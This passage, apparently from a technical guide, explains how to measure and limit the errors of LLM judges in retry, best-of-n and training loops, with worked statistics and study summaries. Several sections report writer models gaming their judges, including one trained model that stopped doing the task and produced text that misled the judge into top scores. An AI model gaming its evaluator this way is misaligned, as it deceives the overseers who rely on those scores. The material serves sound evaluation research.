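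A newer judge was more consistent on a different task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that had not opened every file they were asked to review. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. When given each of 774 inputs eight times, it gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. Of the 69 inputs with split verdicts, 43 were on the boundary between leaving out the gap and falsely claiming a complete review. Noise should produce this pattern, in which most verdicts are stable and the splits are concentrated in borderline cases.

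Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time, and that even 50 votes were not enough on the less stable tasks. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, not whether that verdict is correct.

Averaging repeated verdicts has produced only small gains in accuracy in studies that checked the verdicts against a reference. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model judged which of two runs by an AI agent was correct. Averaging 16 verifications raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, removing about a ninth of its errors. In Landesberg's sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the error in both studies evidently persisted from one scoring to the next.

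The firm can estimate how much averaging would help. Suppose its judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.6. Variances add, so the persistent part of the error has a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Averaging eight scores reduces the noise variance to 0.045, which lowers the total standard deviation to 0.83. The chance of a wrong verdict one point from the threshold falls from 16% to 11%, and more repeats would barely reduce it further.

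The same limit applies to panels of different judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among judges whose errors are correlated. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the formula gives 82%, hardly better than a single judge.

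### Plotting good outputs by score band

Repeated scoring measures the judge's noise, but the firm needs labels to find out how often a given score is wrong. It should divide the judge's scale into bands, draw a random sample of reports from each, and have experts label them without seeing the scores. It can then plot the share of good reports in each band. The bands should extend below the threshold so that the plot also shows how many good reports the gate rejects.

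The table gives the expected result for 10,000 first drafts if the firm is content with a true quality of 7. The last column adds 100 drafts with invented sources, all of which are bad and score 9 or more.

| Score band | Drafts in band before the addition | Share good, normal model | Share good, with 100 faulty drafts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 7.5 | 953 | 30% | 30% |
| 7.5 to 8 | 658 | 43% | 43% |
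| 8 to 8.5 | 401 | 56% | 56% |
| 8.5 to 9 | 216 | 69% | 69% |
| 9 and above | 170 | 84% | 53% |

The share of good reports would rise steadily with the score if not for the blind spot, which makes it fall in the top band. In practice, if the judge misses the same fault in reports at every score, a blind spot may only make the share level off below 100%.

With 100 labels per band, each share has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The drop from 69% to 53% would be about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, enough to justify a closer look. High scores are rare among first drafts, so the firm would have to score about 3,700 drafts to find 100 that reach 9. Scoring a draft costs much less than having an expert label it.

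Sampling the same number of drafts from each band gives too much weight to rare scores. Without the added drafts, a simple average of the three accepted bands gives a precision of 70%, but weighting each band by the number of drafts in it gives the correct figure of 66%.

The bands have to suit the values the judge actually uses. In *VetScore*, most judges' harm ratings were concentrated on a single value, 4, and narrower bands cannot separate outputs with the same score. If the judge answers only yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes how to recover a finer score by dividing the probability the model gave to "yes" by the total it gave to "yes" and "no". This works only if the model provider discloses those probabilities.

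Such a score helps to rank outputs, but the operator can't read it as the chance that an output is good. Landesberg tested this on 490 pairs by comparing the judge's probability that the first answer was better with how often it actually was. Where probabilities taken from the model's word choices averaged 98%, the first answer was better in only 61% of cases. Where probabilities stated by the judge averaged 88%, it was better in 76%. The first answer was better less often when the stated probability was between 60% and 80% (46% of cases) than when it was between 40% and 60% (53%), so even a stated probability needs checking band by band.

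Some studies plot the scores of good and bad outputs separately. *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 105,840 answers that a small verifier model scored from 0 to 1. Correct answers averaged 0.88 and clustered near 1. Incorrect answers averaged 0.60 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.29. In *PRECISE* (2026), an older judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, separated relevant from irrelevant search results more cleanly. It scored nearly all relevant results at 0.5 or above and most irrelevant ones at 0.4 or below.

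Such plots alone don't give the share of good outputs in a score band, because that share, like the gate's precision, also depends on the proportion of good outputs overall. The score-band plot therefore needs new labels whenever the mix of outputs changes, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same.

The last step is to separate noise from blind spots among the labelled errors. The firm can take the bad reports that the judge accepted and have the judge score each one eight more times with the same settings. If a report passes sometimes and fails other times, noise was at least partly responsible for the error. If it passes all eight times, its fault may be in the judge's blind spot, but the judge may also just score it well above the threshold. A report with a 90% chance of passing each time will pass all eight about 43% of the time.

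Expert ratings help to tell these cases apart. If the firm requires a 7, a report that the judge passes eight times and experts rate 6.8 falls just short. A report that the judge scores 9 every time and experts rate 3 almost certainly contains a fault the judge doesn't detect. By reading several such reports, the firm can find out whether they share a fault and, if so, look for it directly.

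## Estimating the error rate when outputs are retried until they pass

A labelled sample of first drafts estimates the gate's precision only for first drafts. Once the system retries its failures, the released outputs also include later attempts, which come mostly from tasks the system does badly. Precision can then fall substantially even though neither the writer nor the judge has changed.

### Precision on a single task

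From here on, let p be the chance that a fresh attempt at a task is good. Write t for the judge's true acceptance rate and f for its false acceptance rate. An attempt is good and passes with probability tp, and it is bad and passes with probability f(1 − p). Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an output is good, given that it passed:

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of good outputs to bad ones:

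odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs (t = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.10). Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, which is 9.5. On an easy task, where 80% of outputs are correct (p = 0.8), the odds rise from 4:1 to 38:1, and precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 97%. On a hard task, where p is 0.05, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:2, and precision is 33%.

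If the system retries by writing each draft from scratch, earlier rejections on the same task don't affect precision, just as they don't affect the spread of accepted scores. They reduce the chances of a good pass and of a bad one by the same factor, so a pass on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be good as a pass on the first. But retrying can't raise precision on the hard task above 33%.

This holds only if every attempt is a new draft. If the system resubmits the same draft, every draft eventually passes because the judge is noisy, and precision falls to p.

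### Easy and hard tasks together

Operators usually have more than one kind of task. Suppose the firm has 1,000 topics, half easy and half hard, with the same values of p, t and f as before. The system retries each topic until a report passes.

| Attempt | Easy topics that pass | Hard topics that pass | Precision on this attempt | Precision of all releases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 71 | 88% | 88% |
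| 2 | 86 | 61 | 71% | 83% |
| 3 | 19 | 52 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 45 | 39% | 77% |
| 5 | 1 | 39 | 35% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 500 in total | 500 in total | falls towards 33% | 65% |

Easy topics pass quickly. After one attempt, 110 easy topics and 429 hard ones remain, and only about one of the roughly 270 topics that reach a fifth attempt is easy. A rejection is therefore evidence that the topic is hard, and acceptance is weaker evidence that an output is good when the topic is hard.

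Retrying without limit adds more bad reports than good ones. The number of bad reports rises from 58 to 346, while the number of good ones rises from 404 to 654.

Using only the average value of p, 0.425, in Bayes' rule gives 88%. That figure is correct for a single attempt but 22 percentage points too high for unlimited attempts.

### Evidence from programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass a limited set of tests are wrong. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises in which each exercise comes with a few tests. They accepted programs that passed these original tests, and used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests for the same exercises, to check whether the programs were correct. For each exercise, they collected at least 200 programs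 from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Since retrying can't raise precision on any one exercise, such a model could never match the accuracy of that single attempt, however many attempts it made.

The wrong programs tended to have errors that the original tests could not detect. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that passed also converted every number to an integer, which made no difference in the original tests because they contained only integers.

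In a second experiment, the researchers gave each correct release a score of 1, each false pass a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and each exercise with no release a score of 0. They shuffled the order of each model's programs 1,000 times and calculated the average score at every cap on the number of attempts, ignoring computing time. The best cap was often below 10, and with a penalty of 4 it was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

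The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts because most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model, much like the firm's topics. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the paper puts 58% of exercises in an easy group, with p at 0.87, and the rest in a hard group, with p at 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives a precision of 84% on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. The paper tries penalties for a false pass ranging from 0.7 to 2 times the value of a correct program. The best cap is three attempts or fewer for all of them.

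The share of false passes rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families than for the other models, so their best retry caps were much higher when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that exercises with poor tests accounted for much of the gap between weak and strong models. A gate's false acceptance rate can therefore vary between tasks as much as the writer's ability does.

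The experiment covers models from 2024 and earlier, short programs, and tests written by people. It also excludes exercises on which the original tests rejected programs that passed the fuller suite, but false rejections would matter less than false acceptances because the system can try again.

### Stronger writers and false acceptance

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same HumanEval data and found that the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding about weaker models because Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong.

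Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, and those few are close enough to correct to pass a weak test. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. An operator who switches from the weak model to the strong one but keeps the weak model's f of 1.5% would predict that only 0.2% of passing programs are wrong.

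If the judge gives a score, resetting the pass threshold for each model is a partial remedy. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. A test suite has no threshold to reset, so the operator has to measure f again or write better tests.

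### A formula for a fixed number of attempts

Iyengar also derives the chance that a system with up to N independent attempts releases a good output. Write a for tp and b for f(1 − p), the chances that an attempt is good and passes or is bad and passes. Then

chance of a good release = a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^N)

The first factor is precision, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. The formula describes a system that generates N outputs and picks one at random from those that pass. It also covers retrying until an output passes, because picking at random from the passing outputs is equivalent to shuffling all N and taking the first that passes.

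On the firm's hard topics, the chance of releasing a good report is 5% with one attempt and 18% with five. It can never exceed a/(a + b), which is 33%. With a cap of N attempts, false acceptances reduce the chance of a good release by at most N times the average value of f, a bound that is useful when N is small. If f averages 1%, false acceptances over five attempts reduce that chance by at most five percentage points.

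When tasks vary in difficulty, the formula has to be applied to each task before the results are averaged. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of problems. Applying the formula to the measured success rate on each problem gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

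Under this formula, more attempts never reduce the chance of success, whereas the value that Stroebl and colleagues measured peaks and then falls. The results differ because Iyengar, unlike Stroebl and colleagues, counts a wrong release and no release as equal failures, so another attempt can't make the outcome worse. An operator who would rather release nothing than something wrong will therefore make too many attempts if they rely on the formula alone.

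In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the judge affects precision only through the ratio t/f, where t and f are the rates at which it passes correct and incorrect outputs. So on a given task with unlimited retries, a majority vote among judges lowers precision exactly when it multiplies f by a larger factor than t. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, drawing one at random for each call and comparing a single call with a majority vote over nine calls.

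On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional rise than for right answers, which went from 93.1% to 95.5%. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, though the average barely moved. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the chance of releasing a correct answer by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

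Using one average value of t and f for all GPQA questions gave a predicted gain of 10 points, twice the real one, because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. Using rates measured on individual questions lowered the prediction to 4.6 points. The firm's example above has the same weakness as the first prediction, since it assumes that the judge is equally accurate on easy and hard topics.

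The formula also assumes that attempts at a task are independent. If a writer keeps producing near-copies of the same answer, 64 attempts may amount to far fewer than 64 separate chances to pass.

### What the judge's error curve adds

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by a different route. They describe the judge by its ROC curve, which plots t against f as the threshold moves, and by Youden's index J, which is t − f. For unlimited retries, their result rearranges to

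precision = p + p(1 − p)J / (acceptance rate)

The acceptance rate is the share of all attempts that pass. The second term is what the gate adds to an unchecked draft, which is 17 points on the firm's easy topics (from 80% to 97%) and 28 points on hard ones (from 5% to 33%). The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the acceptance rate, or 1.3 on easy topics and 7 on hard ones.

A high J is not enough reason to choose a judge for a retry loop. A stricter judge that accepts 60% of good reports and 1% of bad ones has a J of 0.59, against 0.85 for the original, but its precision on hard topics is 76% instead of 33%. It needs about 25 attempts per release instead of 7, so the better precision takes more computing time.

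The paper also considers a limit on coverage, which caps how far selection can move the system away from what the writer would normally produce. As the limit loosens, the shortfall from the best achievable result first grows, may then shrink if the judge is accurate enough, and eventually reaches a plateau. Plain retrying has no such limit, so it goes straight to the plateau. It multiplies the probability of every acceptable draft by 1 divided by the acceptance rate (a factor of 7 on a hard topic). The shortfall at the plateau is one minus precision, so only a better judge or a better writer can reduce it.

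### Revision with feedback

Many systems send the judge's comments back to the writer and ask for a revision. The attempts are then no longer independent, and both p and f change. Comments that identify real faults raise p. But comments also reveal what the judge looks for, so the writer may remove the signs of a fault without fixing it, which raises f.

Suppose revision triples p on a hard topic, from 0.05 to 0.15. If f stays at 0.10, precision rises from 33% to 63%. If f rises to 0.40 because revision removes the faults the judge detects from drafts that are still bad, precision falls to 30%, even though the drafts are better on average. Precision stays the same if f rises to about 0.34. An operator who sees only the rising pass rate cannot tell whether precision rose or fell.

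Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured the outcomes of such a loop. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then checked its own answers and received the verdict and explanation as feedback, over five turns. Across five datasets, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

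Most of this failure was present at the start. In the study's single-round tests, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and the writer has no reason to change an accepted answer. The loop itself raised the false acceptance rate by 9 to 15 percentage points. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. These are small models judging themselves on questions that depend on fine visual detail, so the figures are more useful as a warning about self-checking than as an estimate for a strong, separate judge.

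*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) found that false acceptances ended the refinement of diagram-drawing programs too early. It recommends evaluating a judge's verdicts and comments separately, since a judge may be good at one and poor at the other.

Repeated revision can make outputs worse even without a judge's feedback. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) ran eight rounds in which a model transcribed tables from images and revised them with a judge's feedback. On one dataset, similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and on another it did not change significantly. When the researchers removed the feedback and simply asked for an improvement, similarity on the first dataset fell by the same amount.

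Score improvements need the same control. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), the judge's score for patent drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 after revision guided by its comments. Drafts revised without those comments reached 6.33, so most of the rise did not depend on them. *Vibe Patenting* covers nine inventions and cautions that a higher score from the judge may not mean an equal improvement to a patent professional.

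*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) provides the best counterexample to the worry that revising outputs against a judge exploits the judge's flaws. In its preregistered test, 40 items went through six rounds of revision against a fixed judge. Fresh scoring confirmed a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Scores from judges in another model family, which were not used in the revision, showed no sign that the gain was specific to the original judge. The test could rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but not a smaller one. Since the outside judges were also language models, exploiting a blind spot shared by both families would still have looked like an improvement.

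*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) avoids that difficulty by scoring revisions with a program or an answer key. The paper argues that if the judge that comments and the judge that scores make related errors, those errors register as improvement. It found that revising in response to reports from its "blind" judge made responses worse, both in one round and over three. In the one-round run, that judge listed at least 12 defects in 397 of 1,080 responses, which gave the writer a lot to change.

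Together, these studies do not support a general correction for feedback. Its effect can be positive, neutral or negative, and an operator has to label outputs from the actual loop to find out which.

### Setting the retry cap

The firm can choose its cap without knowing p, t or f for any topic. It needs to log every attempt, including those on topics that never pass, recording the topic, the attempt number, the score, the verdict, and whether the draft was new or a revision. Experts then label a random sample of the reports that passed on each attempt, without seeing the attempt number.

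Let G be the value of a good release and C the cost of a bad one, with no release worth zero. Releasing the reports that pass on attempt k is worthwhile as long as

precision on attempt k > C / (G + C)

If a bad report costs twice what a good one earns, the break-even precision is 67%. In the firm's table, precision is 71% on the second attempt and 50% on the third, so the cap should be two attempts. If a good report earns one unit, the 1,000 topics yield 289 units with one attempt, 307 with two and 272 with three. With unlimited attempts they lose 38 units, which is worse than releasing nothing.

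The precision of all releases so far is the wrong figure for deciding whether to retry. It is still 69% after ten attempts, above the break-even point, because the many good reports from early attempts offset the poor ones from later attempts. An operator who watched only this figure would retry far too often.

The best cap on attempts depends on how large the loss from a bad report is relative to the gain from a good one. The cap is three if the loss equals the gain, one if the loss is four times the gain, and zero if it is eight times the gain. Accounting for computing time lowers the cap further, because the expected gain from an attempt, including the chance that nothing passes, has to exceed the cost of writing and judging another draft.

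Few outputs pass on late attempts, so the precision of those passes is hard to estimate. Only about 39 of the firm's 1,000 topics pass on the fifth attempt, and labelling all of them would still leave a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The firm could pool attempts four to six. If each retry is a fresh draft, it could instead run a pilot that generates a fixed number of drafts for each topic, label those that pass, and shuffle the order of each topic's drafts many times, as Stroebl and colleagues did. One pilot gives an estimate for every cap on attempts up to that number. Iyengar's pilots typically used 8 to 64 samples per task.

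A revision loop has to run in its real order, because each draft depends on the one before. The pilot should continue past the intended cap, and the firm should withhold the late reports. Precision may recover after a dip if comments begin to help, or if the judge's accuracy varies between topics. The firm should then compare the total value at each cap instead of stopping at the first attempt that falls below break-even. The firm needs a new pilot if it changes the writer or the judge.

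The attempt number is only a rough guide to difficulty. If the firm could recognise hard topics in advance, it could send them all to a person and retry the easy ones freely. This would yield 462 units from the easy topics alone, compared with 307 under the best single cap. Without that information, topics that reach the cap should go to a person or stay unanswered. Releasing the highest-scoring rejected draft would let through the bad reports the cap was meant to keep out.

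## Limiting optimisation when the highest score is sought

A firm that keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts also has to choose n. Under the normal model, allowing more drafts always raises the average true quality of the one kept. That average is 7.1 with 10 drafts, 7.8 with 100 and 8.3 with 1,000. Whether this holds for a real judge depends on how well its very highest scores track quality.

### Where the selected draft ranks

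Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so each score can be replaced by its rank u, the share of the writer's drafts on the same task that would score lower. A random draft is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The chance that all n drafts rank at or below u is u^n, so the rank of the selected draft has the density

n × u^(n − 1)

Selecting the highest-scoring of n drafts yields one from the top 1% of the score distribution with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for 10 drafts and 47% for 64. Selection multiplies the probability of any given draft by at most n, so a fault can be at most n times as common among selected drafts as among drafts taken without selection.

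Now let Q(u) be the expected true quality of a draft with rank u. The expected quality of the selected draft is the average of Q under this density:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du, taken from 0 to 1

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity to work out when a larger n does harm. V(n) depends more on the top ranks as n grows, whereas a judge's average accuracy weights all ranks equally.

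The judge's blind spot for invented sources affects the 1% of drafts that contain them. Suppose the judge scores these drafts, whose true quality is 3, above all others. This lowers its accuracy, measured as the share of pairs in which it prefers the better draft, only from 75% to 73.5%, but has a much larger effect on the quality of the draft selected for its high score.

| Drafts (n) | Chance that the selected draft is in the top 1% | Average true quality, normal model | Average true quality with the blind spot |
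|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.73 | 6.58 |
| 9 | 9% | 7.05 | 6.70 |
| 16 | 15% | 7.25 | 6.62 |
| 64 | 47% | 7.66 | 5.45 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.77 | 4.75 |

With the blind spot, the best choice is 9 drafts. Beyond about 42, the firm would do better to pick a draft at random.

### When an extra draft does harm

An extra draft changes the result only if it beats the best one so far. The chance that the best so far ranks below some level u and the new draft ranks above it is u^n × (1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q across all levels, weighted by this chance, gives the value of one more draft:

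V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u)

The weights are never negative, so an extra draft can lower expected quality only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that drafts at some higher rank are worse on average than drafts at a lower one. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does too. The firm can then stop at the first n where another draft brings no gain, because later drafts won't bring one either.

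When the highest-scoring of n drafts is kept, the effect of adding another depends mostly on how quality changes with rank near the top score. This dependence is strongest at u = n/(n + 1), where u is rank by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A fault confined to the top 0.1% of ranks can change the expected quality by at most 1% of the full range of quality at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. A judge that works well with 10 drafts may therefore fail with 1,000, and a trial with 10 is unlikely to reveal the fault.

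### Error tails

Gui and colleagues next ask what would make the curve turn down. They start by modelling the score as true quality, which has a fixed maximum, plus an independent error. A very high score can come from a good draft with a large error or from a bad draft with a slightly larger one. Which is more likely depends on the relative frequency of the two errors.

The table gives a worked example in which half of all drafts are good. Good drafts have a true quality of 1 and bad ones 0. Each column assumes a different kind of error and shows the chance that a draft with a given score is good.

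| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error | Gaussian error, twice as wide for bad drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | almost 0% |

The errors in the firm's model are Gaussian, or normally distributed. Far enough into the tail, a slightly larger error is far less likely, so the highest scores become increasingly reliable signs of good drafts. Quality keeps improving as n grows, though slowly.

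Laplace errors have an exponential tail. In this example, an error one unit larger is 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is. A score of 10 is therefore no better evidence of quality than a score of 2. Generating more drafts eventually stops improving quality, but it doesn't reduce it.

The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here a huge error is almost as likely as one slightly smaller, so an extreme score mainly indicates an extreme error. The chance that the draft is good falls back towards the 50% average. The best n in this example is 11, and with unlimited drafts selection would be no better than picking at random. Mixing even a small share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones eventually has the same result, but a smaller share delays it.

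All three cases assume that the error is independent of quality. The last column drops that assumption, using Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 for bad drafts and 1 for good ones. Bad drafts score lower on average, but their scores vary so much more that they dominate the very highest scores. Picking the top-scoring draft then does worse than picking at random. This could happen if a judge scores sound reports consistently but is sometimes badly fooled by poor ones.

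Picking the highest-scoring of n drafts depends only on how the judge ranks them, so the same reasoning applies to any scale, including one from 0 to 10, where errors cannot be infinitely large. A large n helps if good drafts are more common among the top scorers than among all drafts, and does harm if they are less common.

### Simulations and real answers

Gui and colleagues checked the theory with simulated judges, drawing 20,000 sets of up to 512 drafts for each. In the 54 main cases, Gaussian and Laplace errors never produced a clear fall. The four heaviest-tailed kinds of error produced one at all six levels of correlation between score and quality.

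True quality still fell with a more accurate judge, but it fell later. For the heaviest tail, raising the judge's correlation with true quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss beyond that point from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality. When errors were larger for bad drafts, quality fell in four of six cases, including one in which the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

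Real answers gave much less cause for concern. The researchers had a language model write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 easier problems. Four reward models then scored every answer. When the reward models saw both question and answer, as they normally would, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a clear fall up to n = 256.

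Accuracy clearly fell only when the researchers gave the reward model the answer without the question. On MATH-500, accuracy under the reward model Tulu-3 8B peaked at n = 4 and dropped by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 points more often than average when the question was included, but 3.1 points less often than average when it was removed.

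The missing question may not have caused the drop, because removing it also changed the chat format so that the answer appeared as a user's message. When the researchers kept the normal format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the drop was only 0.8 points and could have been chance.

They also analysed a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They tested thirteen reward models on each of these five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming.

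For Eurus-7B, one of the six, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 points by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second draft onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and to include a description of what the code did.

These results support the ordinary use of best-of-n. An operator with a decent reward model and a few dozen drafts will often gain from selection, and failures in the public data were rare. The results also weaken the practical case against using average accuracy to vet a judge. The six failing reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so a routine accuracy check would have identified them as poor. Across the dataset, low average accuracy predicted where a limit on n would help almost as well as the tail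 measure did (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The simulations show that a judge can be accurate on average and still fail among the highest-scoring drafts, but the public data contain no clear example.

The data are also limited because models from 2024 wrote the answers, the answers were fixed in advance, and 32 answers per prompt are too few to test n = 100. Failures also occur outside programming. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

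### Training on the judge's score

Best-of-n sampling leaves the writing model unchanged and can make a fault at most n times as common. Training has no such limit, so an output that the original model would almost never produce can become the trained model's usual response.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimised against other reward models trained to imitate it. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

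Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with newer judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's.

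The researchers then trained three writer models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to score well with each judge. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the writer models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Nearly all the writers eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. With judges that gave a score immediately, gpt-oss-120b's scores fell by the end of training, whatever the judge's size. With larger judges, the scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalties for moving away from the original model did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tried.

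The next table shows how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary outputs and what happened to the writers trained against that judge. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Writers' scores from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score, with written criteria for each prompt | 0.897 | Low |
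| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.893 | High |

A judge's agreement on ordinary outputs was a poor predictor of what training against it would do. Writers trained against the judge with the highest agreement scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b, while those trained against the judge with the lowest agreement scored highly.

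The high scores were misleading. They increased slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the writers and found that it had stopped doing the task and was consistently using text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The gold judge's instructions already warned against such manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

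The same writer also got inflated scores from a different judge model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the writer's outputs with those of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The writer, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but it scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama writer, trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Writers built on the other two models scored lower, so the exploit varied across runs.

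One plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots when they learned to imitate its reasoning. Reasoning judges that had not imitated it produced writers that exploited only the training judge. GPT-4.1 may share some of those blind spots, since OpenAI made both models, and that would also explain the benchmark result. Whatever the cause, an operator who compared only the two judges' scores would have concluded that training had worked, so someone has to read the outputs too, especially after scores rise suddenly.

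Other training experiments differ on how easily exploits appear. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language-model judges without special training were easy to exploit on school mathematics problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracked specific kinds of wrong answer over 300 training steps, counting only the increase in wrongly accepted answers since the start.

As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer not written in a box. The writer began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A writer that had not been seeded with such answers produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. A judge's blind spot is therefore most dangerous when the writer already produces the fault often enough for training to reinforce it.

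### Comparing training, selection and prompt revision

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and repeatedly revise its standing instructions, keeping whichever version the judge scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with selection and training. It reports no new experiments on language models, but it includes an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a writer can produce five outputs and two judges make different mistakes.

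| Output | Share of drafts | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

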